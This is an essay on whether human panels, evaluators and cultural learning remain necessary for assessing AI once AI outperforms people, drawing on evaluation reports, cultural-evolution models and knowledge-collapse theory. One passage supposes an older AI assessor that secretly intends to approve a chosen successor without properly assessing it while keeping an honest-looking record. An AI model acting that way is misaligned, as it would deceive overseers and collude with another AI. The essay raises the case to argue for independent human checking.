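# Do people still need to learn from one another and make sense of AI together once AI outperforms them?

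## The question and what "necessary" can mean

People learn what AI systems can do, and how dangerous they are, largely through human institutions such as scientific panels, independent evaluators, expert surveys and peer review. As AI systems get better at making these judgments themselves, a dispute has arisen over what should happen to these institutions. Some people think they remain necessary even if AI comes to judge better than anyone who takes part in them. Others think AI can take over their work, and that human participation will come to add mostly delay and error.

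Suppose a company has trained a new AI system and wants to release it. An older AI system has examined the new one and reports that it is safe. Over several years, the older system's safety reports have proved right more often than any expert panel's. If a panel is due to meet anyway, what would it still be for?

The panel might catch a mistake, or its members might learn something that next year's assessors will need. Regulators, insurers and rival companies might act on the panel's judgment when they would not act on the machine's. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and people may want to keep that decision for themselves. Each of these answers can be summarized as "people are still necessary", but the four claims require different evidence and fail under different conditions.

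### Some terms

Cultural learning means acquiring beliefs, skills and norms from other people, through imitation, teaching and testimony, instead of by one's own trial and error. Trial and error alone tends to stop producing improvements. An anthropologist writing in Fast Company Middle East notes that humans have thrown javelins for a few hundred thousand years, and that the winning throw at the 2024 Olympics still fell about 5% short of the 1996 record. Technology has kept improving, and the usual explanation is cumulative culture, which is knowledge that grows over generations until no individual could have invented it alone.

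Collective sensemaking is the process by which a group gathers evidence, argues and arrives at a shared picture of a situation, in this case what AI can do and what risks it poses. Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, describe a group's understanding as moving gradually from vague to clear. They worry that if an AI offers its insight while the group's understanding is still vague, the group may settle on that insight without properly checking it. This is a conjecture so far, but it is relevant to the panel in the example, whose members will probably have the AI's report before they have formed a view.

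Assessment means judging what an AI system can do, how safe it is, or whether its output is correct and important. An expert layer is a stage in an assessment at which named, qualified people design, check, interpret or answer for the judgment. That judgment can be much narrower than whether the system is safe. In September 2026, for example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, a model that Anthropic was about to release. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and ran five tasks to find out whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not try to judge the model's alignment, that is, whether its aims match what people want from it. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text before METR signed off.

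A system outperforms people when it does better than the best available people at a stated task. It could outperform every human panel at predicting accidents and still have aims that nobody would endorse.

### Four readings of "necessary"

On the plainest reading, people are necessary for accuracy, meaning that the verdict is more likely to be right when they take part. Anyone with enough past cases can test this by scoring the AI alone, the panel alone and the two together. The example above does not settle the matter, because a weaker judge can improve a stronger one's results if the two make mistakes on different cases. But if the combination scores no better than the AI alone, the panel is unnecessary on this reading. The security technologist Schneier accepts that consequence for questions of fact in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*. He writes that if an AI were demonstrably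 better than a human at diagnosing cancer from a test result, you would take the AI at once.

Besides giving verdicts, a panel's members devise new tests, notice failures that no existing test covers, and train their replacements. Every later assessor, human or machine, can use this work. So people might be necessary to keep new knowledge coming even in a year when they add nothing to the verdict. Because this claim is about producing knowledge over time, no score on a fixed set of past cases can confirm or refute it. The claim is false if AI systems can discover and check new things without people's contributions.

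The panel might also be necessary for acting on the answer. A regulator who blocks a release wants courts and voters to accept the grounds, and a company that delays wants some assurance that its rivals will delay too. All of them have to believe the verdict and believe that the others do too. A correct report won't achieve this if half of them distrust it, so the panel could be less accurate than the machine and still be more useful. It would stop being useful for this purpose if everyone trusted the machine and knew that everyone else did.

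The last reading concerns self-government. Calling something "safe" involves both a prediction about harm, which a good enough record can support, and a decision about how much harm people will risk and for what benefit. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) compare such decisions with an election. They argue that even if an AI could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the outcome's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. Schneier similarly treats whether a tumour is cancerous as a question of fact, but leaves the right thing to do for people to decide.

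By itself, the election analogy shows that people have to decide, but not that they need experts to go over the technical work again first. Heidari and Mohseni add the premise that people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand, and much of the dispute depends on it. One objection is that patients often contest medical decisions without knowing any pharmacology. Heidari and Mohseni answer that someone in the community does know it, and that others can question that person and hold them to account. If no human understood the grounds for the AI's conclusions, there would be nobody to question.

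### For good, or only for now

Some reasons for keeping people in the process disappear once AI has earned enough trust, while others remain. To separate them, Heidari and Mohseni assume the hardest case for their own position, in which AI does the main work of science with fewer errors, less bias and less effort than human researchers. This assumes only that the AI is competent and leaves its aims open. They give three reasons why people should still understand their own science, meaning that they can explain, criticise and extend a claim rather than accept it on someone's word. First, understanding is valuable in itself. Second, it lets a community notice and correct failures, including those of the AI it relies on. Third, a society that does not understand what it is doing cannot really decide together what to do.

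Of the three reasons, only the one about correcting failures depends on whether AI can be independently checked. A good record does not guarantee that an AI will stay accurate in new territory or that it pursues human ends, and confirming either takes a check that does not rely entirely on the AI systems themselves. Until one exists, people who understand have to do the checking. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this reason would weigh less if someone solved alignment and could verify the solution.

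The older system in the example shows why the check matters. Its record covers only models that companies have already released, and the new model differs from all of them. The record also counts only the harms that have come to light. A system that intended to approve one particular successor without properly assessing it would have the same record as an honest system until it did so. The older system may still be trustworthy, but the evidence for its competence is better than the evidence for its aims. "Transitional" also doesn't have to mean short, because checking a system's aims without relying on AI probably gets harder for people as the systems become more capable.

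On this division, the need for people in making accurate judgments is transitional, and the need for them to keep supplying new knowledge most likely is too. Coordination is harder to classify, because it requires people for as long as enough of those who must act distrust the machine. That distrust could last ten years or indefinitely. Self-government is the best candidate for a permanent need, but Heidari and Mohseni allow that even this could change. They point out that communities confer membership and responsibility, and have changed their minds before about who qualifies. If AI systems could one day answer for their claims as scientists do, the wider community would have to settle how to share direction with them.

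Heidari and Mohseni therefore hold that people should delegate a scientific task only if the community can still understand, defend and contest the result, and that accountable humans should decide which questions matter. (Heidari discloses that Claude suggested the wording of this test, which she adopted with minor changes.) They consider several others' views close to their own. Botvinick and Gershman want humans to choose the problems and to remain the ones who understand. Branas and Levine would leave research questions and final judgments of evidence to humans, and Hochberg and Thrall warn that science may reorganise itself around AI evaluators. Schneier would delegate questions of fact to AI but not questions of judgment. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, want evaluators to measure how well humans and AI perform as a team, because they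 think that testing AI on its own steers developers towards replacing people. Ortmann, by contrast, argues that relying on AI in science requires only that its reliability be established, much as relying on a human expert does.

Most of these papers are about science in general. When AI is used to assess AI, the two systems may come from the same company and have learned from much the same data, a complication that doesn't arise when AI assesses a vaccine or a proof.

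### How far AI outperforms people in late 2026

AI already beats experts at a fair amount of technical work that a computer can score. *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (EconoTimes, 1 December 2026) reported a test in which AI systems had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than the expert's reference solution on 86 of 100 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81. Each system had only one attempt per task, so it is unclear how much these results would vary if the test were repeated.

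AI is now good at building AI. In November, *Singularity-Bench* (2026) compared 11 AI agents with human-built references on six tasks involved in building AI systems. On each of five tasks, at least one agent beat the reference. On the sixth, post-training, in which developers turn a raw model into a usable assistant, three agents roughly matched the reference but none beat it.

The same month, METR published the results of an 11-week assessment inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that each faster cycle leaves assessors less time to verify that a new model is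 safe before it helps to build the next. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public has little to go on and already relies on the word of human assessors for much of this.

AI has done less well at designing assessments. On 20 November METR released a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One of its tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), was to design new AI evaluations. METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. One might discount the researchers' verdict a little because they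 work in the profession the models were trying to imitate. But they found no useful designs at all, and the task is close to what a safety panel does. The older system in the example, with its record better than any panel's, remains hypothetical.

### How people make sense of AI at present

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, August 2026) gives the fullest description of the human side. The researchers used software to identify recurring topics, based on how words cluster, in 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1,391,195 posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They then presented topics from early versions of the topic models to people who work with AI, in 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part both times, so the 57 interviews covered 44 people, including managers, data scientists, researchers and engineers.

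Their main finding is that people cope with AI by using frames, ready-made ways of interpreting it that they pick up, combine and argue over. People turn to frames because of four difficulties: keeping up with the pace of change, explaining AI to those outside their own group, working out who is responsible for its effects, and trading one goal against another. The arguments are about method, mind and morality. On method, people disagree about whether AI should follow rules that experts write or learn from data at ever larger scale. On mind, they disagree about whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a coworker. On morality, they disagree mainly about whether to slow development down or speed it up.

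Speaking about the pace of change in 2023, a participant who worked in AI policy said he was having "a little bit of difficulty thinking beyond the weekend". Senior people said their technical skills were going out of date overnight, which matters for any panel that draws its members from this group.

Frames make the subject manageable by leaving out detail, and sometimes they leave out the part that matters. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a warning that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate it. People who repeat the warning may keep only the first half, which excites investors. They also mention that Sam Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most persistent advocates of slowing AI down, with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. These examples are awkward for anyone who defends human sensemaking on grounds of accuracy.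 They are less of a problem for the argument from self-government, because disagreement over whether to slow AI down is partly about what people want, and better predictions alone would not resolve it.

The study has limits. The interviewees came from the attendance lists of AI events on LinkedIn, all of them spoke English, and one researcher coded all the transcripts. The last interviews took place in 2023, before most of the systems in today's comparisons existed. Anthis and colleagues say they did not measure whether frames change how AI develops.

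The participants' comments on responsibility may be the most relevant to expert panels. When asked who should make the trade-offs, they consistently pointed to other people and institutions. The man who could not think beyond the weekend saw his job as laying out the options for others to choose from. Another participant had sat on the AI ethics committee of a large international organisation. He thought the committee could have agreed on some basic standards, but its members would not propose any, partly because they were frustrated that they could not make the AI itself a moral agent. They eventually walked away.

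## The argument from cultural learning

The people in those interviews made sense of AI largely by borrowing frames from one another. Researchers including Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson, Joseph Henrich, Michael Muthukrishna and Michael Tomasello think that people learn most things in roughly this way, and that this accounts for much of the success of the human species. But the history of the species isn't enough to show that people will still have to learn from one another after AI outperforms them.

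### Know-how that nobody invented alone

In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) criticise the idea that inventions come from the raw processing power of individual brains. They point out that more than one person independently came up with calculus, the telephone and natural selection, which suggests that the ingredients were already in circulation. They argue that human brains grew large mainly because it was useful to learn from others, especially earlier generations, and to pass the results on. Tomasello adds that people also learn as partners, each keeping track of what the other knows and is trying to do.

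Copying helps only if people are choosy about whom they copy. They tend to imitate those who are skilful, successful or prestigious, so improvements spread faster than mistakes. Henrich and Muthukrishna call a population linked in this way a collective brain, and they expect it to innovate faster when its members are more numerous and think in more varied ways. They cite work by Winkler and colleagues on American patents from 1880 to 1940. Counties with more people produced more patents per head, and the effect was stronger where surnames were more diverse, which the researchers took as a sign of varied backgrounds.

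More connection between people usually helps too, but only up to a point. Over a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric. Ford's Model T beat them on price and range in 1908, and they largely vanished from American roads for a century. Henrich and Muthukrishna use the case to show how a well-connected population can settle on a solution before anyone has time to develop a better one. Something similar could happen when people assess AI if every panel starts from the same machine's report.

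Scientific, legal and political institutions are also part of this inheritance. Henrich and Muthukrishna think such institutions can turn a crowd with poor judgment into one with good judgment by regulating who interacts with whom and what counts as a good reason. If so, knowing how to run a panel or review a paper is a skill that people pass on and could lose.

People can improve a technology this way without understanding it. In one experiment, researchers gave students in Lille a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes, and five tries to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each student after the first saw the previous student's last two settings and their results. The average speed on the last try rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students to about 146 for the fifth (the maximum possible was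 about 154). The researchers also asked each student to predict which of two wheels would be faster, and the fifth students did no better than the first.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Their wheels improved at much the same rate. Only 6 of the 56 inherited theories covered both physical factors that matter. Students who inherited a theory about one factor mostly tried settings that fitted it, and they understood the other factor less well than students who had inherited no theory.

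These results make it harder to combine the cultural argument with Heidari and Mohseni's view that people must understand the science they rely on. If people have always got by on know-how they couldn't explain, perhaps they can get by on a machine's know-how too. But the students needed a score. They could keep the better setting because they saw how fast the earlier wheels had gone. People who assess a new AI system often have no such score, because the failure they worry about is rare or has never happened. Keeping whatever seems to have worked is much riskier then.

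### Henrich's model

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) turned this account into an equation to explain why people in Tasmania appear to have lost several technologies. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit contained about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago, and no bone tools from soon after that. Henrich argues that the islanders were as capable as anyone else but had too few people to learn from.

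In the model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, typically by an amount a, and b measures how widely their results vary. Through luck or experiment, a few learners may do better than the person they copied, and the next generation copies the best of them.

Henrich draws the learners' results from a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a long upper tail. Mesoudi, in an online tutorial, *Model 9*, derives the equation in a few lines. The average learner lands 0.577b above the most common result, and the best of N learners lands about b(0.577 + ln N) above it, where ln is the natural logarithm. The most common result in the next generation is that best result minus a. Average skill therefore changes each generation by

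b(0.577 + ln N) − a

Suppose a is 8, b is 1 and N is 5,000, in arbitrary units of skill. The logarithm of 5,000 is 8.52, so the first term is 9.09 and average skill rises by 1.09 per generation. With 1,000 learners it would fall by 0.52. Keeping average skill from falling takes about 1,670 learners for this skill, about 4,550 for a slightly harder one (a = 9) and about 620 for an easier one (a = 7). If the number of learners fell from 5,000 to 1,000, the easiest skill would keep improving while the two harder ones declined. This fits the Tasmanian record, in which stone tools improved a little while bone tools disappeared.

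Skill can improve because learners' results vary, including through mistakes. If everyone copied in the same slightly faulty way, no one would surpass their teacher. Henrich (2006) later explained that by "skill" he also meant knowledge, so in principle the equation covers knowledge about testing AI as well as skill at making fishhooks.

It is best to trust the model for the direction of an effect but not for its size. Some researchers doubt that population size explains the archaeological record, in Tasmania or elsewhere. Mesoudi points out that skill in the model rises or falls forever, which is unrealistic, and that the aim is to find the conditions that cause skill to be gained or lost.

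### AI as a helper and AI as a substitute

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, added AI to Henrich's model. They distinguish people who use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, from people who use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the result. They assume both uses reduce the loss in copying and narrow the spread of results. In their main comparison, using AI as a complement cuts the loss by 20% and the spread by 5%, while using it as a substitute cuts each by half.

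The table applies these cuts to the example above. It is only an illustration, because Zhong and colleagues start from different values.

| Use of AI | Loss in copying (a) | Spread of results (b) | Change in average skill per generation | Average learner compared with the person copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | +1.09 | −7.42 |
| Complement | 6.4 | 0.95 | +2.24 | −5.85 |
| Substitute | 4 | 0.5 | +0.55 | −3.71 |

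The last column shows that someone copying a given expert gets closest to that expert's skill by using AI as a substitute. But the next generation learns from the best of the 5,000, and when the spread is narrow, the best learner isn't far ahead of the rest. Because the substitute halves both a and b, it halves the rate of change, so a skill that was improving improves half as fast and one that was dying out takes twice as long to disappear.

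With Zhong and colleagues' own starting values (a = 1, b = 0.5 and N = 1,000), the same equation gives +2.74 without AI, +2.76 with the complement and +1.37 with the substitute. The substitute still does worst, but the complement barely beats using no AI. Its advantage in the table is large because the skill chosen there is hard to copy.

The substitute can also be the better option. Zhong and colleagues show that the complement is better in the long run when the extra spread that the substitute removes, divided by the extra copying loss that it prevents, exceeds a/(b(0.577 + ln N)), where a and b are the values without AI. In the example, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 0.88, so the complement is better. The right side grows when a skill is hard to learn and beginners tend to make the same mistakes, which Zhong and colleagues think is true of advanced mathematics. It also grows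 when there are few learners. (Their supplement at one point states the opposite effect of population size, but their inequality and simulations both support this reading.) If only 100 people were learning the skill in the example, it would decline under either use of AI, but slightly more slowly with the substitute. Designing tests for the most advanced AI systems could well be a skill of this kind.

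Zhong and colleagues also simulated how each way of using AI spreads. Each person occasionally meets someone else, and is more likely to adopt their way of using AI if they are more skilled. When anyone can meet anyone, only substitution survives. In a separate comparison, one population started with 10% using AI as a complement and another with 10% using it as a substitute. The population with substitute users was ahead initially, but the one with complement users overtook it after 18 generations.

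Zhong and colleagues propose group selection as a safeguard, in which habits spread because the groups that have them do better. They divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups, one that started without AI and two that started with 10% of members using it in one of the two ways. When people made 85% of their comparisons within their own group, the complement eventually spread through the whole population. When the researchers removed the groups, the substitute prevailed again. In a larger set of runs with other settings, the complement spread only when more than about 90% of comparisons were within groups.

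The cuts in a and b in these runs differ from those in the table. Zhong and colleagues say they deliberately chose values for which the complement could benefit a group in the long run, so the simulations show that boundaries between groups can protect variety, but not how often they would in practice. They recommend keeping organisations distinct and training a range of specialised models on different data. For the assessment of AI, that might mean having several teams of evaluators who use different assistants and don't see each other's drafts, though good methods would then spread more slowly between teams.

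The assumption that AI narrows the spread is plausible. Zhong and colleagues cite experiments and observational studies that support it indirectly, but these mostly measure a single round of work, while the model depends on an effect that lasts for generations. A more serious problem for this question is that the AI in the model never discovers anything and only affects how well people copy the best person. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that AI might speed up learning so much that skill reaches a very high level before progress stalls, and that newer AI might by then supply the missing variety, but they did not model either possibility.

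### When everyone copies

In 1988 Alan Rogers found a problem with copying that arises however well people copy. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) illustrates it with 1,000 simulated agents in a world where the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. Agents that investigate for themselves find the best behaviour about 63% of the time, after allowing for the effort of investigating. Agents that copy avoid that effort, but the behaviour they copy may be wrong or out of date.

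Copiers do well while they are rare, because most of the agents they copy have investigated for themselves. As copying spreads, fewer agents gather fresh information, and copying becomes less useful until copiers do no better than investigators. The population then does no better than it would if copying were impossible. In this simulation, its average success is about 0.58 either way. This result, known as Rogers' paradox, is surprising because easy learning from others seems to have helped humans enormously.

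One solution is critical social learning, in which an agent copies first and then investigates for itself if the copied behaviour turns out to be wrong. Copying saves the population effort, while enough agents still check the world for themselves.

Collins and colleagues then added an AI that learns from everyone. At each step its knowledge matches the average of the population, and anyone can consult it without effort. The population again ended up no better off than if nobody copied. Making the AI easier or more reliable to learn from than other people didn't help. Switching it off whenever people could expect to do better by themselves didn't help either, although they then relied on it much less. Critical social learning did make the population better off.

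The formula Collins and colleagues use shows why. Suppose the AI is right 58% of the time, and a person who investigates independently is right 63% of the time. If people investigate whenever the AI is wrong, they get the right answer about 84% of the time. But this calculation assumes that they always recognise a wrong answer, and that ability may be among the first they lose when the AI knows more than they do. The benefit is also smaller when the world changes very quickly, which is a concern if people are trying to understand AI itself.

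Collins and colleagues also let the AI in their model investigate the world for itself. If it did so successfully and with few resources, collective understanding could improve substantially, whether or not people checked its answers. If it used few resources but often went wrong, understanding suffered unless people checked. Human checking therefore matters much more when the AI investigates poorly, and people still need some independent way to find out whether it does.

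In the last set of simulations, learning from the AI made people worse at investigating. Each consultation reduced a person's chance of succeeding alone by a tenth, so seven would roughly halve it. When people could consult only the AI, the population ended up understanding less than it would have without this effect. When people could also learn from each other, though this took more effort, they gradually shifted to doing so and collective understanding stayed high.

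This is the most direct support in these models for people continuing to learn from one another, but it depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that learning from a human never weakens a person's own abilities, which contradicts many students' experience. The second is that the population has many rounds in which to find the better strategy, as successful agents survive and pass on their way of learning. A profession that is losing its ability to check AI may not have enough time for this process to work.

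### Large models as cultural technologies

In Collins and colleagues' first simulations, AI can only pass on what people have found out. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think that this is broadly what today's large models do. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for instance, condenses many details about production into one number that a buyer can act on. A large model similarly produces usable summaries of more text and images than anyone could take in, and can rearrange them in new ways. On this view, a job applicant who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

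This would make human discovery indispensable, since a technology for passing on knowledge depends on someone producing that knowledge. As Farrell and colleagues put it, "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." They add that large models tend to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data, and least accurate about rare or new ones. An AI system with abilities that no earlier system had is clearly a new situation. If a large model assesses it by drawing on what human evaluators have written about older systems, evaluators need to keep writing about new ones.

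But Farrell and colleagues are describing the technology of early 2025. They accept that an artificial system could in principle investigate the world, revise its beliefs and form new goals, but they judged existing attempts very far from human abilities. Since then, AI systems have beaten expert reference solutions on most of the scientific programs and AI-building tasks described earlier. A system probably could not do that merely by repeating what people had written. It may have only recombined human ideas, but Henrich and Muthukrishna hold that most human innovation is recombination too. Farrell and colleagues themselves hope that large models will reveal connections that no individual could see.

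Their description fits the design of assessments better, at least for now, because METR's researchers found none of the AI-written evaluation designs useful. Farrell and colleagues also make a historical point that holds even if the models come to make real discoveries. Print eventually led to editors, peer review and libel laws, and markets led to deposit insurance and securities regulators, but people inside and outside the industries had to work for these and keep revising them.

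### From past need to future need

The strongest objection to the cultural argument comes from an explanation of why humans have culture. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces culture to three limits. A person has less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime, has one brain with a fixed capacity for computation, and cannot transfer the contents of that brain directly to anyone else. Teaching, language, scientific journals and companies are ways of working around these limits.

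Machines need not share human limits on experience, computing power and communication. Griffiths notes that GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens (fragments of text), which he compares to the number of words a person would produce by talking continuously for more than 5,000 years. Engineers can add computing power and copy what one system has learned directly into another. When a person dies, whatever they knew and hadn't passed on is lost, but a machine could send its data to another copy before being destroyed. Griffiths concludes that AI systems would need teaching and language among themselves only if they had to be separate individuals, as people are.

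Henrich's equation supports the same conclusion. A skill needs many learners only because people lose some of it in copying. If nothing is lost (a is zero) and some variation remains, average skill rises even with a single learner. If no one tries anything new either, b is also zero and skill stays the same. Machines that copied perfectly and kept exploring would not lose skills in the way Henrich thinks the Tasmanians did. They might still benefit from variety, and perhaps from something like a society of AI agents, but nothing in this argument requires that society to include people. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) claims that any general intelligence depends on transmission and institutions, but concedes that humans are the only example anyone can study.

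A defender of human institutions can reply that people will keep their limits however good the machines become. Human lives will still be short, and nobody will be able to download a colleague's judgment. To know much about AI, people will have to learn most of it from someone or something else. This is a good reply to anyone who expects individuals to keep up on their own. However, it only explains how people would have to learn about AI if they need to. The defender must give a separate reason why they need to know about it, such as to catch the AI's failures or to govern themselves.

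The reply also leaves open who the teacher should be. If the problem is that people have little time to learn, a machine that chose the best examples for each student might help more than a human teacher. That would still be cultural learning in a sense, since much of what the machine taught would have come from people, but it wouldn't require people to learn from each other.

A better reason for caution is that copying the most successful person works partly because that person usually wants much the same things as the people copying them. A fisher with full nets was probably trying to catch fish, and so are the neighbours who copy the nets. With an AI system, as with the older system in the opening example, a good record is weaker evidence that its aims match people's own, so people need other evidence before they learn from it as they would from a successful neighbour. Somebody has to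 gather that evidence, and in Rogers' model this is the agent who takes on the burden of investigating while everyone else copies without it.

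## Shared knowledge as a public good that AI may run down

Someone who investigates a problem does all the work, but anyone can copy what they find. A software engineer who spends a day tracking down a rare bug is rewarded when her own system works again. If she spends another hour explaining the fix on a public forum, and this saves a thousand other engineers five minutes each, she saves them more than eighty hours in total. But she gains almost nothing from writing the explanation, so she may not bother.

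Shared knowledge is a public good, meaning everyone can use it whether or not they helped produce it. People tend to produce too little of such goods, and this was true of shared knowledge long before AI. Universities and research grants exist partly to make up the shortfall.

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a purely theoretical working paper, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue that AI could make the shortage much worse. They describe how a community could lose its general knowledge even while everyone in it receives excellent advice.

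### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

A doctor needs general knowledge about how diseases work and context-specific knowledge about what is wrong with a particular patient. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a good decision requires both. In their model, general knowledge may have some value by itself, but context-specific knowledge has none without general knowledge to interpret it.

They also assume that the same effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about her patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. She does it for the patient, and her contribution to the profession is too small a part of the total to affect how hard she works.

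Suppose an AI system gives a doctor accurate advice about each patient. She has less reason to work through the case herself, so she puts in less effort and the profession learns less from her. This year's decisions may be better than ever, but next year's doctors inherit less general knowledge, which makes the details of a case less useful to them and gives them even less reason to learn.

For the safety panel in the opening example, the context-specific question is whether the new system is safe to release. The general knowledge is how AI systems fail and which tests still catch those failures. If the older system answers the question well, the panel's members have less reason to do the investigation that would have taught them the general knowledge.

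### A worked example

Let X stand for how precisely a community knows the general facts of its field, so that 1/X is its remaining uncertainty. In each period, human effort adds an inflow k to X. The world also changes, which makes some of the old knowledge out of date and adds an amount S to the uncertainty:

1/X(next) = S + 1/(X + k)

Suppose S is 0.1, X is 2 and k is 0.5. Learning raises X to 2.5, which lowers the uncertainty from 0.5 to 0.4. Change in the world then adds 0.1 to the uncertainty, which brings it back to 0.5 and X back to 2. An inflow of 0.5 therefore holds X at 2 indefinitely.

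If the inflow halves to 0.25, X falls to 1.84 in the next period and settles near 1.46. If the inflow stops, the uncertainty grows by 0.1 every period. X falls to 1 after five periods and 0.1 after 95, and keeps falling towards 0.

Acemoglu and colleagues count a general judgment as good if it is within one unit of the truth. The chance of this is 2Φ(√X) − 1, where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. Halving the community's learning lowers X from 2 to 1.46, which reduces the chance only from about 0.84 to 0.77. Most of the decline comes as X falls further, and the chance is about 0.25 when X is 0.1.

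The faster a field changes, the more people have to learn to keep their shared knowledge at the same level. If S were 0.4, an inflow of 0.5 would hold X at only about 0.9, and the chance of a good general judgment would be about 0.66. Knowledge about AI probably goes out of date faster than knowledge about most things.

### When a decline becomes a collapse

The example assumes a fixed inflow. With any steady inflow, however small, X settles above zero. X can fall to zero only if the inflow keeps shrinking as X shrinks. This happens in the model because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying a particular case.

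But a smaller stock of knowledge also takes less effort to maintain. Near zero, a stock one tenth as large needs only about a hundredth of the inflow, so a full collapse requires effort to fall to less than about a hundredth of what it was. The reward for effort falls only to about 0.32 of what it was, because near zero it is proportional to the square root of the stock, X. Since 0.32 to the fourth power is about a hundredth, a full collapse requires effort to change by more than 4% for each 1% change in its reward.

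In the model, e units of effort reduce a person's utility by e^α/α. When the exponent α is close to 1, each extra unit reduces utility by nearly the same amount as the one before, so a small change in the reward changes effort a lot. The 4% boundary corresponds to an α of 1.25. A 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by 10% when α is 2 and by 41% when α is 1.2.

The table starts with X at 2 and shows its final value if AI advice lowers the reward for effort. It leaves out diminishing returns to a person's own effort, which would make the response smaller.

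| Fall in the reward for effort | Long-run X when α = 1.5 | Long-run X when α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 1.89 | 1.48 |
| 10% | 1.77 | 0.71 |
| 11% | 1.75 | 0 |

When α is 1.2, a 10% fall leaves X at 0.71, but an 11% fall takes it to zero. The full model has the same kind of jump. Below a critical level of AI accuracy, a community's general knowledge settles at a high level if it starts with enough, and falls to zero if it starts with too little. As the AI becomes more accurate, the high level falls and the starting amount needed to reach it rises, until the two meet at the critical accuracy. Above that accuracy, general knowledge falls to zero however much the community starts with.

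An elasticity of 4 is large, since people would do about a third less learning if the reward for it fell by 10%. Nobody has measured whether effort is this responsive, and Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, think the whole argument depends on it. They expect doctors, lawyers and engineers to keep learning because of licences, liability and reputation, and they expect effort to be more responsive where nobody monitors it. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory training makes effort less responsive. An elasticity of 4 is easier to believe for volunteers on a forum than for people whose job is to evaluate AI.

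Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* had earlier used the phrase "knowledge collapse" for a different problem. Language models tend to produce output near the centre of the range they learned from, so Peterson argues that public understanding could narrow if people rely on them because they are cheap. People might still know common things as well as before but lose unusual ones, which is closer to the loss of variety in Zhong and colleagues' simulations. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) describes a third mechanism. Each person gains by using AI, but widespread use can make the AI itself worse, because models retrained on earlier models' output lose diversity and accuracy.

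### Whether more accurate advice leaves people better off

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, making AI more accurate can help at first, but beyond some point it makes people worse off in the long run. Once the AI's advice is nearly always right, further accuracy adds little. But each further loss of general knowledge does more harm, because less of it is left.

This can happen even if effort isn't highly responsive. With α above 1.25, there is no trap at zero, and X stays positive at any given accuracy. But as accuracy increases without limit, effort falls toward zero, and long-run welfare still approaches zero. So compulsory training may prevent a sudden collapse, but within the model it doesn't make an extremely accurate AI harmless.

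The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that specific advice is worthless to someone without general knowledge. This seems too strong. A patient can benefit from an AI telling her which pill to take without understanding the disease herself, as long as someone or something does. Acemoglu and colleagues can reply that AI still depends on what people find out. That reply is much weaker if AI does its own research, as is the view of large models as cultural technologies.

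Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility under the heading of synthetic data. In games, searches for algorithms and formal proofs, a computer can check answers automatically, so AI can produce new knowledge without people. Their model adds this as a constant inflow of knowledge, so X never falls to zero, although more accurate advice still lowers it.

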